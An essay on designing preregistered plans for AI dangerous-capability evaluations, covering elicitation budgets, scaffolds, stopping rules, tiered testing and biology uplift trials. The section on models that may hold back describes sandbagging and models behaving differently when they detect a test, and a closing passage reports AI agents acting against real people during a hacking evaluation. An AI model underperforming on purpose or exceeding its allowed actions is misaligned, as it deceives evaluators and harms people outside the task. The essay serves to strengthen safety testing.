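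If testers may improvise without limit and then report only that the model failed, readers can't tell whether they searched for three months or gave up after an afternoon. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Testers can avoid this conflict by registering the rules of the search without fixing its steps in advance. The rules cover how much effort they will spend, which tasks they may experiment on, and what will make them stop or investigate further.

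### How far elicitation moves a score

Much of the recent evidence concerns how much computing power a model may use on a task, which testers usually limit by capping tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps on several benchmarks far above their usual level. They also let the models submit more than one answer and summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space.

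| Benchmark | Usual cap in tokens | Raised cap | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
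| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models gained little on the two software benchmarks partly because the usual caps were already high. But on HealthBench they gained almost nothing even from a budget more than 600 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running an exploit to see whether it works. A budget that is far too small for a hacking test may therefore be ample for biology questions, so testers have to measure the budget each kind of task needs.

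Raising the token cap has a large effect on hacking test results. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

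Even a cap of 50 million may be too low. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at that cap. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. If a model is still improving at the cap, its score is only a lower bound on its capability.

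The choice of scaffold can also change a model's score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered a comparison of three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 4 to 6 points.

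The 28-point figure calls for caution because the simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and reports the change. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. In an older comparison that Starace cites, by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), one Claude model scored 33% on a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

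AISI similarly found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. Testers who reuse last year's budget may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than they underestimated its predecessor. In other cases, the tasks are too easy to show a model's limits. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI needed longer tasks to find where they would fail.

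### Models that may hold back

A model may also deliberately underperform. It might recognise a test and fail it, or somebody might have trained it to fail particular tasks, a possibility that AISI raised in its early account of testing. Testers cannot plan for this with a fixed script, because the model's behaviour may depend on the script. If they keep repeating the same registered prompt, they will keep getting the same false failure.

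The governments of nine countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes. The network's July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, warns that models may behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test. It asks testers to report whenever a model mentions that it is being tested. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure that.

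A plan can reserve part of the elicitation budget for this problem and list the signs that would lead testers to use that reserve. Heron's testers might look more closely if the model fails easy tasks that its predecessor solved, if it shows every skill a network requires but never combines them, or if its score jumps after a little extra training.

How well testers can find a model's hidden abilities depends on their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers who can read a model's written reasoning are better able to distinguish a refusal or an unusually poor effort from a real limit. Further training on the testers' own data can bring out hidden abilities, and examining the model's internal workings can uncover some that prompts miss. But outside testers can often only send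 prompts and read replies. A plan should state what access its testers have, and a team that can only send prompts should not claim to have ruled out deliberate underperformance.

### A plan for Heron's search

Heron's first plan gave elicitation one line: 200 hours on 15 other networks. A fuller version might contain these rules.

| Part of the search | What the testers register |
|---|---|
| Minimum effort | 200 hours of staff time over at least 20 working days, and up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
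| Where they may experiment | The 15 development networks only; nobody runs Heron on the 40 held-out networks until the setup is final |
| When they may stop | After the minimum, once five new ideas in a row have failed to improve the development score and a larger token budget no longer helps |
| When they must go deeper | If Heron takes over any development network completely, or shows a listed sign of holding back |
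| What they record | Every change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes they abandoned |
| What they do last | Run the final setup on the held-out networks, then explore freely and report those results separately |

The minimum search effort should depend on the threat. Heron's plan concerns a criminal group with money but no skilled hackers, so the testers should search at least as hard as such a group could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for listing elicitation methods without showing that they match the effort a malicious user would make.

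Computing is often the cheaper part of the budget. In the joint study with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run capped at 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of Heron's 40 networks would cost about $2,000. Guidelines from 2024 for testing autonomous models recommended a larger computing budget, worth at least twice the cost of the human labour a task would need. For a network that takes a $100-an-hour expert 20 hours, that is at least $4,000 per attempt.

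Staff time is harder to get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests and try basic prompts, but they usually can't build a new scaffold or repeat a test that broke. A registered minimum of 20 business days would commit the developer as well as the testers.

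### Twenty setups and one lucky winner

Testers who try many setups (combinations of prompts, settings and scaffolding) will tend to choose one that was partly lucky. Suppose they try 20 setups on 50 development tasks, every setup has a true success rate of 30%, and the scores are independent. Each setup will solve 15 tasks on average, but the best of the 20 will solve about 21 on average, an apparent success rate of 42%. The chance that at least one setup scores 40% or more is about 83%.

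All the setups are equally good, so the testers have not found a better one. If they publish the winning setup's development score, they overstate the model's ability by 12 points and may report that it has crossed a threshold when it has not. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) cites a recent paper on correcting it in AI benchmarks.

Held-out tasks remove the bias from choosing a winner. The testers choose the winning setup, stop changing it, and run it on 50 tasks that played no part in the choice. Its expected score is 30% again, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to new tasks. One run on 50 tasks will still land between 18% and 42% about 96% of the time, and only more tasks will narrow that range.

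If the setups really differ in performance, the development tasks help the testers find a better one, and the held-out score shows how much of the apparent improvement is real.

But an attacker could try all 20 setups on the same target, so the testers also have to register whether one trial may include attempts with different setups.

The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Testers use two to five tasks to learn how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune the setup, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guidance lists tuning on the final tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

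Those proportions would not suit Heron. Its testers have 55 networks, so a final set of 20–30% would contain only 11 to 16. Even if Heron failed on all of them, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be between 17% and 24%, which offers little reassurance because the testers consider 20% dangerous. With 40 held-out networks, the bound would be about 7%. The guidance describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and concerns simpler automated tests, so Heron's testers could reasonably reverse them, as long as 15 networks are enough to develop a good setup.

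### A small budget, measured precisely

Held-out tasks don't protect against the opposite error, in which testers accurately measure a weak setup. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million.

Suppose two teams test that model, and each can use up to 2 billion tokens. The first team makes 1,000 attempts, capped at 2 million tokens each, and 50 succeed. It estimates a success rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%. If the threshold is 20%, the model appears to be safely below it. The second team makes only 40 attempts, capped at 50 million tokens each, and 12 succeed. It estimates a success rate of 30%, but the confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

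The first team's result is the wrong one to rely on if attackers can use 50 million tokens, even though it looks much more scientific. Its margin of error covers only random variation between attempts at 2 million tokens. Collecting another thousand attempts would make the estimate even more precise but no closer to 30%.

A plan can guard against this by requiring the testers to report the score at several budgets. They can get all these scores from one set of runs by running each attempt to the largest budget and noting when it first succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves this way. Readers can then see whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

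Testers should also decide what feedback the model gets during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. The feedback should match what would be available in the threat scenario. A hacker usually learns at once whether an attack worked, whereas somebody trying to grow a virus may wait weeks.

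### When to stop

A stopping rule for the token budget can use the slope of that curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and convert the difference into points gained per tenfold increase in tokens:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They describe the remaining growth as weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a convention for describing curves, and meeting it on a small test is poor evidence of a plateau. Heron's testers have 75 attempts, five at each of 15 development networks. One extra success between 25 million and 50 million tokens adds 1.3 points, which the formula turns into 4.4 points per tenfold increase. Heron can therefore pass only if there are no new successes in that range. Even then, the true share of attempts that succeed there could be as high as 4%, equivalent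 to 13 points per tenfold increase. Testers who want to show that a curve has flattened need many more attempts, and the plan should specify how many.

AISI is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget", by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a search for what a model can do shouldn't stop there, because a wealthy attacker may be willing to pay more.

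A flat curve also has several possible causes. On The Last Ones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both flattened, but Sonnet 4.5 had probably got stuck near the start, while Mythos Preview was completing most of the steps. A curve that is flat with one scaffold may rise with another, so testers need a second rule for when to stop looking for better setups.

The 2024 guidelines contain an early version of such a rule. They sort failures by how easily somebody could fix them. When a failure is superficial, such as a refusal, a broken tool or a prompt that cuts off the instructions, testers must either fix it, even if it first appears in the final test, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures are real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, and testers must make a good-faith effort to overcome them on the development tasks. The last group is trade-offs,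 where a fix for one task would make the model worse at another. Testers may stop once they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the top five if new causes keep appearing.

The guidelines were informed guesses, and their writers had not yet used them in a full evaluation. They are still useful for a registered plan because an outsider can read the failed attempts and check how the testers classified each one. Heron's rule of five failed ideas in a row is easier to count but also easier to abuse. A team in a hurry can try five bad ideas, so a reviewer would need to see the ideas in the log.

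### When to test more deeply

Few testers have the resources to use their most thorough methods on every model. AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers, in which worrying or surprising results at one tier lead to testing at the next.

| Tier | What testers do | How long it takes | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting | The starting point |
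| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies and some expert testing | 1–2 weeks | Signs of a relevant increase over the best earlier models |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with an uplift trial | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results at the standard tier |

The scheme is sensible, but its first decision relies on its weakest elicitation. A model that scores 5% in the light tier might never reach the standard tier, where it could have scored 30%. AISI recognised this problem and called the rate of false negatives in lower tiers an open question.

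The framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised for its elicitation has a safer trigger for in-depth testing than AISI's scheme. Its developer promises in-depth tests whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous proficiency, so an unclear result leads to more testing. Under AISI's scheme, in-depth testing begins only after the light tier finds a sign of danger.

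Testers could register a low numerical trigger for moving a model from the light tier to the standard one. For Heron, the trigger might be a single complete takeover, or getting more than halfway into three networks. Testers could also send one model in four to the standard tier regardless of its first score. After a dozen models, they would have some evidence of how often the light tier misses something.

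Release schedules limit how many tiers a tester can finish. A tester with five days can finish only the light tier, and one with 20 working days has time for the first two but probably not the third. The plan has to specify whether the release will be delayed if the trigger for the elevated tier fires a week before it.

### The log of changes

During elicitation, testers may change the setup dozens of times. The International Network asks them to log what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results, and to list the settings they discarded. It also describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, but logging is more practical at this stage because testers don't need to know in advance what they will try.

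Testers can register some changes as conditional rules. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a staged plan for behavioural experiments on AI models. For example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Heron's testers could register a rule to double the token budget if more than a tenth of failed attempts run out of tokens.

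Conditional rules also save time. According to *AMEND++* (2026), clinical investigators often have to amend approved trials, and regulators may take several weeks to review a change. AI testers with 20 working days can't wait that long for permission to rewrite a prompt. They should be free to make any change on the development tasks, as long as they log it. They should need a formal amendment only to change the held-out tasks, the scoring or the decision rule.

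Researchers in neighbouring fields already keep such records. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgments, lists 17 dated amendments to its first plan and separates those made before any model data existed from the rest. For changes made after seeing data, the researchers reported the verdict under both the old choice and the new one. The registered plan for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) called for five runs of an AI research system and excluded its pilot. After seeing three of the results, the researchers amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. The change is questionable, but readers know when it was made and can exclude the pilot themselves.

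Testers should be careful about copying registered rules that cap how many times researchers can modify a system. The plan for *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a system that generates personalised content, set such a cap. This makes sense when researchers hope for a high score, because each modification is another chance to get one by luck. In a dangerous capability assessment, a cap would give testers a reason to stop looking, so they need a minimum number of modifications instead. The plan also required the researchers to keep every failed attempt, and barred them from tuning the system on the final test data and then presenting the same data as fresh evidence. Both rules suit dangerous capability assessments too.

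Starace's list of departures from the plan shows why keeping such a log can matter. The plan called for turning on the models' reasoning mode, but Starace left it off because the cost was unpredictable. The comparison between scaffolds was still fair because all the models had the same handicap, but in a danger test the same decision could hide a capability. Starace also completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs and never carried out the registered check on held-out questions.

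After testers have run the final setup on the held-out tasks, they may explore freely, and a new success still counts even if the idea for it came after that run.

### What adaptive trials can lend

Medical researchers have long run adaptive trials, in which interim results may lead them to stop early, enrol more patients or drop a dose that isn't working. They write down in advance when they will examine the results and which results permit which change.

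Each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. If investigators test a useless drug at the usual 5% level after every fifth of the patients, the chance that at least one test appears significant is about 14%. They can keep that chance at or below 5% by dividing the 5% among the looks, for example by allowing 1% at each. Because later looks include the earlier patients, the tests overlap, and a slightly looser limit of about 1.6% at each look is enough. Statisticians worked out such methods decades ago, and *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* cites a 1977 *Biometrika* paper on them.

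Newer methods let researchers look after every single result. *CELEUS* (2026) applies them to language models, using a quantity called an e-process, which works like a bettor's bankroll. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets, network by network, against the claim that Heron's true success rate is at least 20%. Each failure by Heron multiplies the money by 1.1875, and each success cuts it to a quarter. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the bettor breaks even on average:

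0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1

If the true rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The testers can therefore check after every network and reject the claim as soon as the bettor has $20, with at most a 5% risk of error.

Heron would have to fail on 18 networks in a row for that to happen, or on 26 if it succeeded on one along the way. If the testers had committed to a fixed number of networks, 14 straight failures would have been enough. The four extra networks are needed because the testers are free to stop at any time.

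*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which researchers start with a stated belief about the success rate and update it with each result. The updated belief depends on the starting belief but not on the rule for stopping the test. Because a developer could choose a starting belief that favors the result it wants, the plan should register that belief too. The method also assumes that the tasks come in random order and that the model behaves consistently throughout.

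Testers can use any of these methods for the final run on held-out tasks, where the setup no longer changes. They can also use a futility rule, which *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) describes as stopping an experiment when continuing can't answer its question. The testers can rule out the capability only if Heron takes over 3 networks or fewer. After a fourth takeover, they know they can't rule it out, and could start preparing the second test while they find out whether Heron reaches 8.

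The savings may be smaller than they look. *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer graded answers than other methods, but it needs the model's answers to the whole pool of questions before it can choose which ones to grade. This helps when expensive experts do the grading, but it helps less in a hacking test, where grading is nearly free and the runs themselves cost money.

None of these methods can determine when testers should stop looking for a better setup. They estimate one fixed quantity, such as the effect of a drug or the success rate of a finished setup, while elicitation is a search for the highest success rate that any setup can produce. The closest medical equivalent is a trial that compares several doses and keeps the best, but its investigators have a short, complete list of doses, and nobody has a complete list of scaffolds. An error budget can account for repeated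 looks at Heron's current setup, but not for the chance that a user will invent a better one later.

### Objections to a registered budget

A registered minimum could become the maximum, with a developer in a hurry stopping at hour 200 and saying that it has met the standard. This danger is greatest when the minimum is low, because registration then makes a weak search look official. Heron's plan reduces the danger by also requiring testers to continue until they run out of useful ideas and reach a budget at which extra tokens no longer help. Readers can check the second condition on the published curve. The 2024 guidelines add that another team should try to beat the score afterwards. If it succeeds easily, the first search was inadequate even though it met the minimum. For outside testers who now get less than a week, a minimum of 20 days would still be a large improvement.

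A developer or model could also game a known budget. If the cap is 50 million tokens, a developer could choose tasks that take 80 million, or a model could hold back until its budget runs out. To counter this, the testers can register a random extension. After the main run, they randomly draw 8 of the networks that Heron failed to enter and give it ten times the budget on each. If the larger budget would let Heron into 30% of such networks, it would have about a 94% chance of entering at least one of the 8. At the highest price AISI paid per token, each extended attempt would cost about $600. The developer knows that an extension is coming but not which networks it will cover, and the testers could keep its size secret until the end.

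A developer might also search in private for a setup that scores badly, and then register it as the plan. Vaccaro's template would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped the plan. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can still lie. For a dangerous capability test, the disclosure should also list the highest score from any earlier run. If the registered setup scores well below that, the developer would have to explain why it didn't use the stronger setup.

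## Registered trials of AI help with laboratory biology

In an uplift trial, the participants do most of the elicitation. The investigators decide who gets the AI, for how long and with how much training, and can register these decisions before the trial starts. They don't have to predict which prompts will work, because participants can try whatever they like.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them all a four-hour course on using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic,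 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

Participants worked on five tasks with low-risk materials and no technical guidance from staff. Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

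Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before investigators learned who was in which group. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

### One main outcome among many

The investigators also measured success on each task, speed, number of attempts and partial progress. The table gives P values for some of these results. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as favourable to AI as the one observed, if AI had no effect.

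| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Main outcome, registered before the trial | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (P = 0.759) |
| Success on each task after the warm-up | Secondary, planned before unblinding | Largest difference in cell culture: 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | Supporting, planned before unblinding | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without (P = 0.025) |
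| Average success across tasks, from a statistical model | Chosen after the results | 1.42 times as high with AI; 95% range 0.74 to 2.62 |
| How far people got through the steps of each task | Exploratory | Further with AI on every task, with a probability of 81–96% |

Without a registered main outcome, people could have emphasized whichever result suited them, such as cell culture among regular attenders to raise the alarm, or molecular cloning, where 16% of the AI group and 18% of the internet group succeeded, to reassure. Readers can give both results less weight because they know neither was the main outcome.

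The cell culture result still deserves attention because the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. But all three measurements come from the same people doing the same task, so they do not confirm one another as separate trials would. Hong and colleagues also tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which leaves up to about a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

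The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, because each task measures a different skill. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) favour lenient corrections in uplift trials, because strict ones can hide a real danger, and recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected values.

Investigators can leave out the labels when they summarise a trial for the public. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, follows the main result with a "best estimate" that AI multiplies the average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4. It does not mention that this range comes from the statistical model chosen after the results. The registered comparison gives a wider range, from 0.24 to 2.62.

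### Changes after registration

By their own account, Hong and colleagues departed from the first registration in two ways that affected the main outcome.

The investigators had planned to compare the groups with a two-proportion z-test, which is unreliable when few people succeed. The later analysis plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers. By then the investigators evidently knew that few people had finished, but not which group those people were in. The change made no difference to the main result, because the AI group had done slightly worse, but it did affect the result for cell culture. A standard z-test there gives a P value of about 0.04, below the usual 0.05 limit, while Fisher's test gives 0.059. If the investigators had switched tests after unblinding, readers might have suspected them of hiding a worrying result.

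They also lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, after the trial but before unblinding. They explain that they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original threshold, and they set the new one at the level their own staff achieved. The reason is sound, but the paper gives results only for the new threshold. Reporting results for both thresholds would have shown whether the change affected the result of four completions against five.

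The team made some smaller amendments during the trial. On the second day, for example, it relaxed the condition for moving on from the warm-up task because few people were meeting it.

The investigators disclosed all these changes and give the registration numbers and the addresses of the plan and analysis code. Their own list of departures is still weaker evidence than an outsider's comparison, as Goldacre and colleagues found in medicine. The team made the random assignment to groups unusually easy to check by registering in advance the times at which it would take numbers from a public randomness service run by NIST. This prevented anyone from repeating the draw until the groups looked favourable.

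### Four completions against five

Although the trial was registered, too few participants succeeded for it to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. In the actual results, two more completions in the AI group would have turned an apparent disadvantage of 21% into an advantage of 18%.

The investigators calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result. At the internet group's completion rate, a trial would need about 700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

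"No significant difference" is weak reassurance because the results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that investigators state beforehand the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then test whether the data rule it out. They give a fivefold increase as an example. Hong and colleagues' results rule out an increase that large, but not a doubling. Their paper doesn't mention a threshold for concern, so readers have to choose one after seeing the results.

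Forecasts can partly fill this gap. In a companion survey, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so the result surprised them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that respondents would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Investigators planning the next trial could register a limit based on such estimates.

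The trial may also have understated how much the models could help a more skilled user. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so more prompting alone might not have helped. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better tools built on the models could make them more useful.

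The models were also getting old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, as Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. A review published that September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

### Smaller trials run by a developer

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview. Both tested planning on paper, so they show less about whether people could carry out the work than Hong and colleagues' trial does.

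In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained.

| Group | People | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic also reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the two newer models' groups over three. The Opus 4.5 group did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, so the extra day or chance may have mattered about as much as the choice of model.

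Anthropic says it would consider the result of this trial notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors. Readers can check the conclusion against this cut-off, but they cannot tell when Anthropic set it. The average was 4.3, so a modest change in the cut-off would not have altered the conclusion.

In the other trial, ten people used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic describes no comparison group. The result would have counted as notable if at least one plan was both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. The graders found no such plan.

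Anthropic's account does not mention registering either trial or randomly assigning participants to groups. Outsiders can't check whether these were the planned outcomes or whether the company ran other comparisons. Both trials used an earlier version of the model because they took longer than the automated tests. Anthropic judged from automated scores that the earlier version was about as capable as the one it released.

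Earlier trials are often even harder to check. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public results from uplift studies, most of them by developers. They found no sample size for four and available data for only one. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run some on older models. According to the institute, Anthropic's trial had groups of 8 to 10 people.

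*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports substantial uplift for novices across eight sets of computer-based problems. A developer with both this kind of evidence and a laboratory trial should state in its registered plan which will count for more.

Hong and colleagues were not wholly independent of developers either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund their trial and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the design. If the board had blocked publication, a public registration would at least have shown that the trial existed.

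### Easier to register than to finish in time

Like a clinical trial, an uplift trial has a clear start, and nobody had a result from Hong and colleagues' trial before its first session. It would also be much harder to repeat the trial and choose among the results than with an automated test, because a developer would struggle to put another 153 people through eight weeks of laboratory work unnoticed.

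Blinding gives investigators some room to correct a plan honestly. Hong and colleagues could change their statistical test after learning that few people had finished, because they did not know which group the change would favour. In an automated test of a single model, by contrast, anyone who sees the total score has seen the result. Registration also adds little paperwork to a trial with human participants. Hong and colleagues had to write most of their plan anyway, because an ethics board had to approve the protocol and every amendment.

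Time is the main obstacle. One of the trial's researchers says in a post for METR (2026) that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

The researcher considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Two well-known biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, and such tests often become too easy for models within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to the total. Comparing that model separately with the others would require another group of participants, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest it would have to be large.

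The same post proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quick benchmarks for each new model. If a trial revealed a danger, developers could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. The researcher limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse and to cases where a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them when the trial ends.

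Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance. This would save time, but there are too few comparable trials to fit a reliable formula. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that had outscored experts on biology questions made no clear difference to whether novices finished the laboratory work, so benchmark scores may not predict uplift well.

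## Plans written before the model exists

Developers release models so often that testers may not have time to write and register a plan for each one, even though automated tests are much quicker than a laboratory trial. The developer may also change the model between the plan and the test. Testers can instead register one standing plan and apply it to every later model that meets the conditions stated in it.

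### Release dates and testing time

In autumn 2026 OpenAI launched or updated its main models five times in 75 days. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Its system card for updated versions of Sol and Luna, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), followed on 7 October. It published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The longest gap was 22 days, which is shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, in the European code of practice.

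SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, the day OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.1 Terra. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It had 18 days in all, but only a week with the versions OpenAI was considering for launch.

Other testers have had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists published testing periods up to April 2026. According to the list, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The blogger compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some entries by hand. Many developers also never disclose the testing period, so the listed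 periods may not be typical.

A team with three working days can't write a plan, have it reviewed and carry it out, but it may have time to carry out one that already exists.

### What can change before the test

Vaccaro asks researchers to register the exact model version and the date they accessed it, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-6 Sol under the same name 15 days after launch, so a plan that named only "GPT-6 Sol" no longer identified a single version.

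Some results carry over between model versions better than others. The versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Their scores on a virology test, excluding refused questions, ranged only from about 59% to 62%. But on a test of whether the model would help evade DNA screening, one variant had a refusal rate of 2.1%, and the rate rose to 100% after OpenAI replaced that variant. A plan could let testers reuse the virology score after a change of safeguards, but they would have to repeat the refusal test.

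Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a four-week test, so the tested checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may differ from the released one. Waiting for the final checkpoint is also risky. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. To address both problems, a plan can require a full test before wide internal use and a shorter one on the release version.

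Testers also change their own tools. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. AISI had given the agents internet access because attackers have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. A model tested under the new controls could therefore score lower than an equally capable one tested before.

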